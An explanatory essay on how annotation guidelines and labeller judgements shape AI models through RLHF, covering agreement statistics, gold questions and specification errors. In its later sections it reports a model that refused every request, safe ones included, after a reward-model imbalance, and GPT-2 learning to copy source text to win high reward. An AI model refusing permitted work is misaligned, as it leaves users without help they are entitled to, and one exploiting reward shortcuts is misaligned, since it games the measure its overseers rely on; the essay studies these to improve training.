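# What annotators know about flawed labelling guidelines, and how researchers can learn it

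## How labelling guidelines shape an AI model

Data annotation attaches human judgements to text, images or other data so that developers can use them to train or test an AI model. Companies pay annotators to label items, compare or correct a model's answers, or write new examples. Annotators work from written guidelines that explain how to judge each item, such as what counts as a harmful reply or whether a shorter summary is better than a more complete one. A model trained on the resulting labels takes on the judgements in the guidelines, along with any flaws in them.

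Nobody can write guidelines that foresee every case. An annotator who applies them to several hundred conversations will find cases they do not cover and rules that produce plainly bad labels, often before the researchers who wrote the guidelines do. How reliably annotators recognise such flaws, and how much of what they notice reaches anyone who can change the guidelines, are empirical questions.

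### One judgement, from guidelines to model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, in a stage called pre-training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that after this stage the model tends to reproduce the patterns of that text, including harmful speech. Developers then use human judgements to push it towards the answers they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

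Nieman Lab describes an annotator named Partika, who rates real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT. If a user has asked for a cover letter based on a job description, she checks that the letter includes the experience the description specifies, makes grammatical sense and has a suitable tone.

An annotator's judgement starts from guidelines owned by the requester, the company or research team that orders the labels. OpenAI publishes its most general rules in the Model Spec. It wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended researchers and AI trainers to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. The instructions for a single project are narrower, and outsiders seldom see them.

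Requesters usually reach annotators through a vendor, a platform or outsourcing firm that recruits the workers and gives them the instructions. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier (Partika's platform), DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these vendors, and OpenAI and Meta among the companies they supply. A contributor to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff recalled that she was given Slack channels to join and long Google documents on how to rate answers for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, and then an online assessment. The onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid US$350.

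The annotator then judges the item. On some projects, a second worker reviews the result. If several people have judged the same item, the requester combines their labels, often by majority vote.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score.

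The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If its scores for two answers differ by d, it predicts that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is about 73% when d is 1. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a single misjudged ranking can affect many pairs in the data.

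In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model had learned from about 33,000 prompts. It then scored answers to another 31,000 with no human labels, so the annotators' judgements influenced those scores only through what the reward model had learned from them.

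Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure had instilled the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

### The work in 2026 and the people who do it

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photo), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI answers) and production (writing something new). All three persist, but much of the paid work for language models has moved towards evaluation and production. Annotators compare and rate answers, criticise or correct them, and write rubrics (lists of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer).

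A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such automatic test. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, which are lists of what good work in their field consists of. A grader, usually another language model, can then score answers against a rubric, much as a reward model would.

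The article describes the work of a writer it calls Katya on a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria that made the answer ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Managers called the company buying the data only "the client". Annotators on a project like this write part of the guidelines themselves, because their criteria become the standard for judging every later answer.

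OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several ChatGPT replies. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI told Cox that a filter removes personal information first, and acknowledged that some gets through. The guide requires reviewers to escalate conversations that contain such information or raise safety concerns, but this rule doesn't cover problems with the instructions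 themselves.

Other developers do similar work. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic confirmed human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints a 2025 *Guardian* investigation into contracted raters of Gemini. One of them, a technical writer from Texas, had expected to write but instead rated and moderated AI output.

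Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $133 each a day, but pay varies widely. Most of Partika's projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States. Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more. A good part of this workforce now has special knowledge of the subject, which matters when a lawyer reports that a legal rubric is wrong.

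### Agreement and gold questions

A requester with 50,000 labels cannot check them all, and has no correct answers to check most of them against. Requesters usually measure agreement instead, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called this quite high, comparing it with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier summarisation project.

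Raw agreement flatters easy tasks, because two people who label at random will also coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, removes the share that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators read the same 100 replies and each marks 10 as harmful, with 4 in common, they both pass 84 and therefore agree on 88. Two people who each flagged a random tenth of the replies would agree on about 82% by chance, both flagging 1% and both passing 81%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is more informative than the raw 88% here because the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 16 replies that either of them thought harmful. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of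 about 0.45, assuming that two people guessing would choose the same answer half the time.

Kappa is one of many measures of agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures and find no settled threshold for a good score on any of them. They also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several said they pursued high agreement because reviewers expect it, though they doubted it showed that their labels were correct. This incentive is a familiar one, but interviews with ten North American researchers can't establish how commercial vendors behave.

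The other common check is the gold question, an item whose answer the requester has decided in advance and which is mixed, unannounced, into the ordinary work. If an annotator gets 19 out of 20 gold questions right, the requester has some reason to trust that annotator's other few hundred labels. An annotator who gets 11 right may lose access to the project. Gold questions catch people who click at random or have not read the instructions, but only where the questions resemble the rest of the data. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that an unrepresentative set will systematically miss problems. OpenAI used a related test in hiring. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT team tended to turn away candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time.

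### Why more votes do not repair a bad rule

Both checks work well against carelessness, as does majority voting. Suppose five annotators independently choose between two labels for an item, and each makes a careless mistake 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them make a mistake on the same item, which has a probability of 5.8%. With eleven annotators, the probability of a wrong majority falls to 1.2%.

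Suppose the rubric for the cover letter contains only the three criteria on Partika's list. A user pastes in an advertisement for a nursing job, and the model writes a letter claiming five years on a hospital ward, which the user never mentioned. The letter includes the experience in the job description, and its grammar and tone are fine. An annotator who follows the rubric must pass it, although any sensible requester would want it to fail. The only annotators who give the right label are those who misapply the rubric by mistake.

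| Annotators voting | Majority wrong when the rule is right | Majority wrong when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Extra votes and extra care both bring the label closer to what the guidelines prescribe, even when the guidelines are wrong. Five annotators who never made a mistake would pass the letter with the invented nursing career every time. The fault doesn't show in agreement rates either, since in this example two annotators agree on 68% of items under both the sound rule and the faulty one. Gold questions can make matters worse, because the requester writes their answers with the same rule in mind. If the letter is a gold question, an annotator who fails it on principle is marked wrong and can't be told apart from someone who wasn't paying attention.

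The two kinds of mistake also have different effects in training. Random slips follow no pattern, so a reward model with enough data largely averages them out. A faulty rule produces a regular pattern, which is what a reward model is built to find, so the model would also give high scores to invented experience in letters that no annotator has read.

Real annotators are less independent than the arithmetic assumes. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may misread the concept or resolve an unclear instruction in the same way, and so agree while all being wrong. The researchers use "error" only for cases where the annotator did not follow the instructions. They distinguish it from ambiguity (too little information in the instructions), impossibility (too little information in the item), subjectivity, and a mismatch between the annotator's identity and the people whose judgement the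 requester wanted. Retraining or removing annotators helps with error but does not fix an unclear instruction. The cover letter example fits none of the five categories neatly, because the instructions were clear and the annotators followed them. In measurement theory, it is a failure of validity, because the labels are consistent but do not measure what the requester cared about.

### What the annotator is there to do

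Calling the nursing letter a mistake assumes a standard outside the rubric. That standard is obvious for the letter, but much less obvious for a reply that has to be "appropriately warm". Whether a guideline is flawed depends on whose judgement the labels are meant to represent. Coyne distinguishes three answers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this view, a guideline is flawed when annotators who follow it faithfully produce labels that the designers would reject if they saw the item. Gold questions and agreement between annotators both make good sense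 here. Annotators can tell the designers about cases they had not thought of, but cannot be right about a label the designers disagree with, because Coyne holds that the designers have no reason to let such a label stand.

When labels serve as evidence, annotators supply information that the designers lack, so the designers can be wrong. Coyne's example is whether a model has stated a medication dosage correctly. If the guidelines tell annotators to follow a reference sheet that is out of date, the guideline is flawed even if the designers stand by it, and a pharmacist's objection is a reason to change it. Annotators may also supply facts about other people, such as whether a community finds the language of a popular song offensive. The aim is then to measure the spread of opinion, so high agreement is no longer a sign of quality. A guideline goes wrong here if it invites annotators to report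 company policy, or if the requester discards unusual answers as noise.

Authority is the least familiar of the three models. The annotators settle a question because of who they are, like a small legislature. Coyne would use it for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The annotators must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers must agree to follow their decision. Workers whom a vendor has selected by CV and interview do not meet the first condition. A guideline is flawed under this model when it takes the decision away from the group, for example by supplying worked examples that show the "correct" verdict, although the same examples would be a virtue under extension.

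The value of an annotator's complaint therefore depends on the annotator's role. Under extension it is a useful query, and under evidence it is possible proof of a mistake. Under authority, the group may be entitled to reject the question altogether. The roles can overlap. Designers may simply want the model to be accurate about dosages, in which case extending their judgement means deferring to whoever knows. I expect this overlap is common among companies that hire doctors and lawyers, though Coyne's argument is conceptual and he does not measure how often it happens.

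The distinction also complicates the obvious remedy for bad guidelines, letting annotators talk to researchers, because a channel for reporting problems also exposes annotators to the researchers' opinions. In early RLHF work at Anthropic, researchers told annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, a design that Coyne classes as evidence. But the team also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne considers this a minor inconsistency, because the researchers' opinions diluted the independent judgements they were paying for, though he allows that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

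Most guidelines do not tell annotators which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could reasonably read as asking for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, meaning that different people's labels answer different questions. He suggests that it may partly explain why agreement in RLHF projects is often low, and that annotators may be unable to put the dilemma into words. The InstructGPT results give this idea only mixed support. The project's annotators agreed about as often as the researchers on the earlier summarisation project had, and a second group, hired by OpenAI without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Neither agreement rate shows whether the annotators were answering the same question.

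## Instructions that leave the answer open

Two careful annotators can follow the same guidelines and label the same item differently when the guidelines don't contain enough information to determine the label. Many such cases arise in labelling street scenes for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. Annotators mark the cars, people and signs in camera images and other sensor data, and developers use the results to train software that detects obstacles.

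Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about annotation problems for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. A university researcher said that guidelines had not strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. It was unclear, for example, whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. Another interviewee had used a US list of object types that had no entry for trams.

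Guidelines can be very long and still leave gaps. A specialist at an annotation company complained that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand what to do. Interviewees also said that annotators lacked channels for asking questions, and that a carmaker's requirements could be incomplete or altered by the time its suppliers passed them on to annotators. A quality expert at the annotation company was most struck by the lack of a feedback loop, which meant that teams could not adjust their approach during a project and repeated their mistakes. According to a machine learning expert, annotators often said they would do better if they knew what the labels were for.

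That last remark is second-hand. Only one interviewee was listed as an annotation expert, and the rest were mainly engineers, researchers and specialists in quality or perception. The study is therefore better evidence of what people around the annotators notice than of what annotators know. Saeeda and colleagues also cut 64 candidate problems to 18 by dropping every problem that came up three times or fewer. This makes sense for a catalogue of common faults, but it would have removed any gap that only one person had spotted.

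### What annotators do when the rules run out

Some annotators ask for help when instructions leave the answer open. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) watched nine workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, decide whether tweets were misogynistic hate speech. The workers shared their screens and explained their choices. One said she would normally message the requester for more guidance when instructions were this thin.

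The others mostly worked out their own approach. One worker counted doubtful tweets as hate speech to be cautious. Based on past tasks, the woman who would have messaged the requester expected true hate speech to go beyond political incorrectness, for example by calling for violence. Another worker looked up unfamiliar words in Urban Dictionary, and several scanned for particular words or phrases. One man wanted a third category for a borderline tweet but had only two options, so he chose "hate speech". He added that his answers could depend on his mood that day.

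The cautious worker and the one who looked for calls to violence could easily give opposite labels to a crude insult with no threat in it. Each would be following a private rule, one that an annotator adopts for cases the guidelines leave open and that is never added to the guidelines. Nine American crowd workers can't show how common such rules are, but they show how easily people with the same instructions adopt different ones.

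Annotators employed by a company can consult colleagues and managers. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In Buenos Aires, a potential client wanted a team to classify the vehicles entering a petrol station but left the categories to them. The team quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they counted, they added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most.

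On ordinary projects at the company, an annotator's question went to a reviewer, then to the team leader, then to quality assurance and finally to the client. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators at both companies resolved doubts more by asking superiors than by discussing them with each other. In Sofia, a coordinator answered questions on Slack and called annotators into the office when their labels diverged. These sessions, which the founder called "alignment meetings", made the labels more uniform, but the researchers found that the companies kept no record of the criteria behind such decisions. Someone who later reads only the guidelines and the labels therefore cannot tell that annotators had questions.

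Annotators also agree more when they can see a colleague's answer. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, if someone refuses a COVID vaccine because she wants to have babies one day, the unstated premise is that vaccines cause infertility. Two other people then checked the annotations, and they agreed with the original annotators more often than those annotators agreed with each other, because they were choosing among existing answers. The researchers did not take the higher agreement as evidence that the majority was right.

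Annotators can also miss a gap. On another project in Sofia, they assigned each face in a set of photos a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although the company's annotators were refugees and migrants from that region. The label for men changed from "man" to "old man" at 65. The coordinator thought the task was easy, pointed to the area around a person's eyes to show how he judged age, and said nobody had asked him a question about the project. Some interviewees simplified their answers because their English was limited, so they may have had unexpressed doubts. Either way, managers have little reason to take a lack of questions as a sign that the instructions are clear.

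### One scooter, five remedies

The right response to a disputed label depends on why people dispute it. Harvey and colleagues identified their five sources of annotation problems by reviewing 132 papers published between 1972 and 2026 and interviewing ten researchers. All ten had annotated data and nine had also managed annotation, but the study did not test the categories on people who label for a living.

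Suppose a requester wants a box around every relevant pedestrian. One annotator draws a box around a man on an electric scooter and another does not. The scooter case is invented, but the remedies follow those Harvey and colleagues propose.

| Source | Why the labels differ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The guidelines exclude anyone on wheels, and one annotator forgot | Give feedback or retrain; remove the annotator if it continues |
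| Ambiguity | The guidelines do not define "relevant" | Define it, using scooters as an example, and label the affected images again |
| Impossibility | The image is too blurred to show whether the man is walking or riding | Find a sharper frame or drop the image |
| Subjectivity | "Relevant" means "likely to enter the road", and the annotators read his intentions differently | Replace this with something visible, such as distance from the kerb |
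| Annotator identity | The requester wanted the judgement of local drivers, and one annotator has never driven there | Use labels only from the intended group |

In every row, the requester sees one box and one missing box. A manager who treats all of these as errors, and perhaps refuses to pay for them, leaves "relevant" undefined. The annotators are often better able to tell the cases apart. Someone who could not make out the figure knows that, and so does someone who searched the guidelines for scooters and found nothing. Someone who has forgotten a rule is less likely to realise it.

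The sources are not always clearly separate. Harvey and colleagues propose better instructions or a revised set of labels for both ambiguity and subjectivity. Those remedies suit a requester who wants one consistent answer, but they would be a mistake if the aim were to find out how differently people judge a pedestrian's intentions.

Chatbot conversations raise a similar difficulty. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which annotators had preferred different answers to the same prompt, 100 from each of two datasets. Some disagreements arose because the user's request had more than one valid interpretation. This is what Harvey and colleagues call impossibility, since no guideline can reveal what the user meant. A guideline could still tell annotators how to handle such requests, for instance by preferring an answer that asks the user to clarify.

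Harvey and colleagues suggest two ways to learn more about the source of a disagreement. One is to let annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which would have helped the man who wanted a third category. The other is to give the same person the same item again later, which researchers rarely do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it. Repeat labelling can catch guesses, since an annotator who was guessing may change her answer, but it can't show whether a consistent answer comes from the guidelines, a personal conviction or a private rule.

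### How high agreement can hide a gap

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing a measure of agreement, gives the usual interpretation that high agreement suggests clear guidelines, while low agreement can point to incomplete instructions, poor training or a subjective task. But high agreement is not reliable evidence of clear guidelines when unclear cases are a small part of the data.

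Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items as positive or negative. The guidelines settle 950 of them, and both annotators get all of these right. The other 50 are borderline, and each annotator decides them by a mental coin toss. They will agree on about 25 of the 50 by chance, so their labels will match on about 975 items, or 97.5%. If 100 of the clear items were positive, kappa would still be about 0.89. Few requesters would rewrite their guidelines after seeing agreement this high.

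A requester who looks through the 25 disagreements will find only half of the borderline items, because the other half look as settled as the clear ones. If both annotators instead adopt the same private rule, such as "when in doubt, negative", they will agree on all 1,000 items and leave no disagreements to check. If they adopt opposite rules, they will disagree on 50 items, which is 95% agreement, even though the guidelines leave the same 50 items open in all three cases.

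Adding annotators helps to expose the borderline items only if the annotators are guessing. Five people tossing coins would all agree on about 3 of the 50 items, so nearly all the others would show up as disagreements. But if all five applied the same private rule, they would agree on every item. They are quite likely to share a rule if they have worked on the same earlier projects or attended the same alignment meetings. The borderline items can also matter more than their 5% share of the data suggests. If they are the only scooters in a driving dataset, the model learns about scooters from that dataset only through them.

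*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a comparable result with AI annotators. Models from three families labelled students' difficulties in maths tutoring conversations. The models agreed more with each other than with the human consensus, and they made systematic errors in the same direction.

A newcomer can sometimes expose a rule that other human annotators share. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had psychologists and doctoral students use a codebook to decide whether news stories and Reddit posts expressed stigma. In the third round, two returning annotators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of 150 texts, while a new annotator found it in 66.7%. The returning annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the texts, but with the newcomer on only 54% and 55%.

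One possible explanation is that the returning annotators had developed a shared threshold while discussing earlier disagreements, which the codebook didn't fully capture. But the newcomer may have misunderstood the codebook, and the team had also added a new decision rule before this round. The returning pair's own agreement was far from perfect, so any threshold they shared was loose.

The project on unstated premises is broader evidence that the guidelines alone do not determine the labels. Its researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of about 185 tweets. They attribute most of the variation to which three annotators labelled each batch. The choice of annotators can't explain all of it, because one trio's alpha ranged from 0.324 to 0.544 across three batches.

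This project also asked annotators to write out the missing premise or conclusion. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* notes that annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. An agreement score counts these cases as successes.

In the example of 1,000 items, each annotator could probably have picked out many of the 50 borderline cases and explained how they decided them. The requester would need this information to repair the guidelines, but it isn't recorded in the labels or the agreement score. Annotators can't supply the answer the requester would have wanted, and the Buenos Aires team that tried to guess it had no way to check.

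### Values, carelessness and fatigue

Not every disagreement points to a flaw in the instructions. Before the interviews, Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 other workers label tweets and answer questions about themselves. Left-leaning workers matched the researchers' labels 70% of the time, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for those in the centre. The workers then labelled a second set of tweets using five defined categories of hate speech, with two examples of each. The left-leaning group was still ahead by about 15 percentage points. Agreement on whether a tweet was hate speech barely changed, with alpha rising from 0.149 to 0.161.

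These scores measure agreement with three researchers who have their own values, so they do not show that left-leaning workers were right. But they suggest that much of the disagreement remains even with more precise definitions. In interviews, though, most of the nine workers said they put the requester's instructions above their own views, largely because they are not paid for rejected tasks.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose between two answers without having an underlying preference. In these cases, a clearer guideline could give them a reason to choose, but it would not reveal an existing opinion.

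Carelessness also causes errors. While the team studying unstated premises was developing its guidelines, one annotator gave valid answers interrupted by runs of off-topic ones, often towards the end of a set of tweets. The researchers suspected lapses of attention or mental overload and left the annotator out of the final project. The timing of mistakes helps distinguish such lapses from unclear rules, since an unclear rule should cause trouble with the same kind of tweet wherever it appears. Even the annotators they kept found that their work deteriorated after about two hours a day.

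### The limits of longer guidelines

Writing down the missing rule can work well when a guideline is ambiguous. Baes and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce their team's decisions about whether a text expressed stigma, described someone's experience of it, or both. With definitions and examples, GPT-5.5 matched the team on 69% of 87 texts. When the researchers added the decision rules written for their annotators, it matched 82%. The sample is small, but the rules evidently added information missing from the definitions and examples.

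Every added rule also gives annotators more to read and remember. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers who want to earn as much as possible for their time may skim or ignore long instructions. One of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues described the trade-off between covering everything and keeping the guidelines to a manageable length. An annotator who misses a rule in a long document will fall back on their own, as they would if the guidelines had no such rule, but the requester can now call the resulting label an error.

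Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested whether more detailed instructions improve annotation. They had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images, using one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone did not significantly improve on the short one. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, in which the outline missed the instrument completely, by a median of 34% across the five annotation providers. Most of the improvement was on difficult images.

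Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor images. The annotators expected both fuller text and pictures to help, but the experiment supported them only about the pictures. The experiment tested a single visual task, so extra text may still help annotators judge a chatbot's answers. But the result suggests that annotators may be more reliable about where instructions fail than about how to fix them.

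Even long instructions can leave gaps. A testing expert at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that nobody can write explicit instructions for a situation they do not know exists. Requesters can add such cases as they are discovered. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a workflow in which workers look for unclear images, which then serve as examples for the people labelling.

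## Instructions that are clear but ask for the wrong thing

A specification error occurs when annotators follow a clear rule but produce labels that don't capture what the requester wanted. The cover letter with the invented nursing career was hypothetical, but OpenAI has published several real examples from its own projects. Academic researchers have found others in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models.

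### The summariser that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to teach the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers working through Scale AI read a text and chose the best of four summaries. The team used 60,000 of these choices to train GPT-2 by RLHF.

The instructions were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information that wasn't in the text or, for news articles, quotations that didn't appear there word for word. There was no rule against copying. Along with the instructions, Scale received about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves.

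GPT-2 learned to summarise texts by copying from them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) compares its summaries with those of other versions of the model. A sentence counts as "new" if it does not appear in the source text. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts of each kind.

| Summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
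|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.7% | 98.9% | not given | not given |
| GPT-2 before this training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on people's summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on people's summaries, then on labels | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Trained on labels alone | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied now and then, and the labellers rewarded those summaries, which were accurate. If this is right, the labellers did what the instructions asked, and the instructions were at fault.

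But accuracy can't explain all of the labellers' choices. They preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human summaries, by similar margins. The researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labellers who wanted to work fast looked for copied sentences and chose the summary that had them. If so, those labellers weren't following the instructions, which asked for the important points.

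The two explanations are compatible, and the data don't show how much each contributed. The agreement rates are consistent with labellers sharing a shortcut. On Reddit posts, two labellers chose the same summary 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. These figures come from the appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper; the main text gives 46% for agreement between labellers and researchers, apparently by mistake. However, the sample was small, and the summaries came from GPT-2 before training, when it seldom copied.

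Training can turn a mild preference into near-universal behaviour. The algorithm rewarded GPT-2 for a high score from the reward model and penalised it for drifting away from what the original model would have written. A model that balanced the two ideally would multiply the original odds of one kind of summary over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. For news articles, β was 0.1. The researchers scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a difference of 0.6 would be moderate. If copied summaries scored 0.6 higher on average, the odds of copying would rise by a factor of e^6, or about 400, and a model that originally copied 8% of the time would copy about 97% of the time after training.

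The example simplifies by treating each summary as either copied or not, but its result is close to what happened. The share of copied sentences in news summaries rose from 8.3% to 97.5%. A labeller who slightly preferred copied sentences could not have foreseen this from her own choices.

The researchers write that they failed to detect and penalise the labellers' shortcut. New labels went into training within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. Scale used gold questions, but built them from items on which several trusted labellers agreed. If those labellers also favoured copied sentences, the gold questions would have marked the shortcut as correct.

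Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of only choosing the best one. They propose this mainly to reduce disagreement, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still accept that the other has found a fault. It would also have let labellers report that a summary merely repeated the article.

### Self-harm answers and a model that refused everything

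Safety instructions are harder to write, because they must cover both when a model should refuse and how. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured answers with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

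This example is weak evidence that bad instructions produce a bad model, though people sometimes cite it for that. Mu and colleagues give it one sentence, don't say how many annotators were involved, and don't claim that a trained model went on to give foreign users the US number. They blame underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases. No rule asked for a US number, so this is a case of ambiguity. It does show that noticing a problem can depend on who the annotator is, since one in Nairobi would immediately spot an error that one in Ohio might miss.

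A second incident in the same project had far larger consequences. The annotators had labelled similar conversations for months and knew the safety policy well. For each prompt, they had the model generate four answers and rated them from 1 to 7. If a request was unsafe, a short, polite refusal earned a 7, a clumsy refusal earned less, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1. If a request was safe, the model was meant to help. The researchers also asked for diverse answers to each prompt.

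After the first round of training, the model got a perfect safety score because it refused every request in the evaluation set, including the safe ones.

The problem was the mix of examples, not the individual ratings. To learn that refusing a safe request is bad, the reward model needed examples in which annotators had given such a refusal a low rating. The instructions didn't specify how many safe prompts should include one, and only about a third did. There were as many unsafe prompts as safe ones, and each unsafe prompt supplied a refusal with a high rating, so the training data contained about three highly rated refusals for every low-rated one. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

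The researchers noticed the imbalance only after training had finished. They repaired the data by adding low-rated refusals to the safe prompts, using a list of about 50 refusals they had compiled by hand. Every week, they had audited samples of the annotators' work to look for gaps in the instructions. They explained "diverse" with concrete examples as a result, but did not find the imbalance in time.

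Their longer-term remedy was to rely less on annotators. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true of an answer. They added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the reward model's score. The method needed labels for only 518 answers, which the researchers supplied themselves. It directly penalises refusals of safe requests, so it does not depend on the balance of examples. In the team's own blind evaluation, the resulting model complied with 97% of safe requests, compared with 85% for the model trained on the repaired human data. However, it was slightly more likely to produce unsafe content.

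Replacing human annotators with an automated grader makes a flawed rule quicker to correct, because a change takes effect across all the data at once. But it also removes people who might have questioned the rule. If the policy required a US hotline number in every answer about self-harm, the grader would reward answers that included it, even for users in other countries.

### When workers imitate the examples

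Worked examples are a common remedy for vague instructions, but they can introduce an error of their own. Many benchmarks of language understanding consist of questions that crowd workers wrote after reading a short task description and a few examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 of these benchmarks. They identified by hand the most common wording pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the questions the workers wrote.

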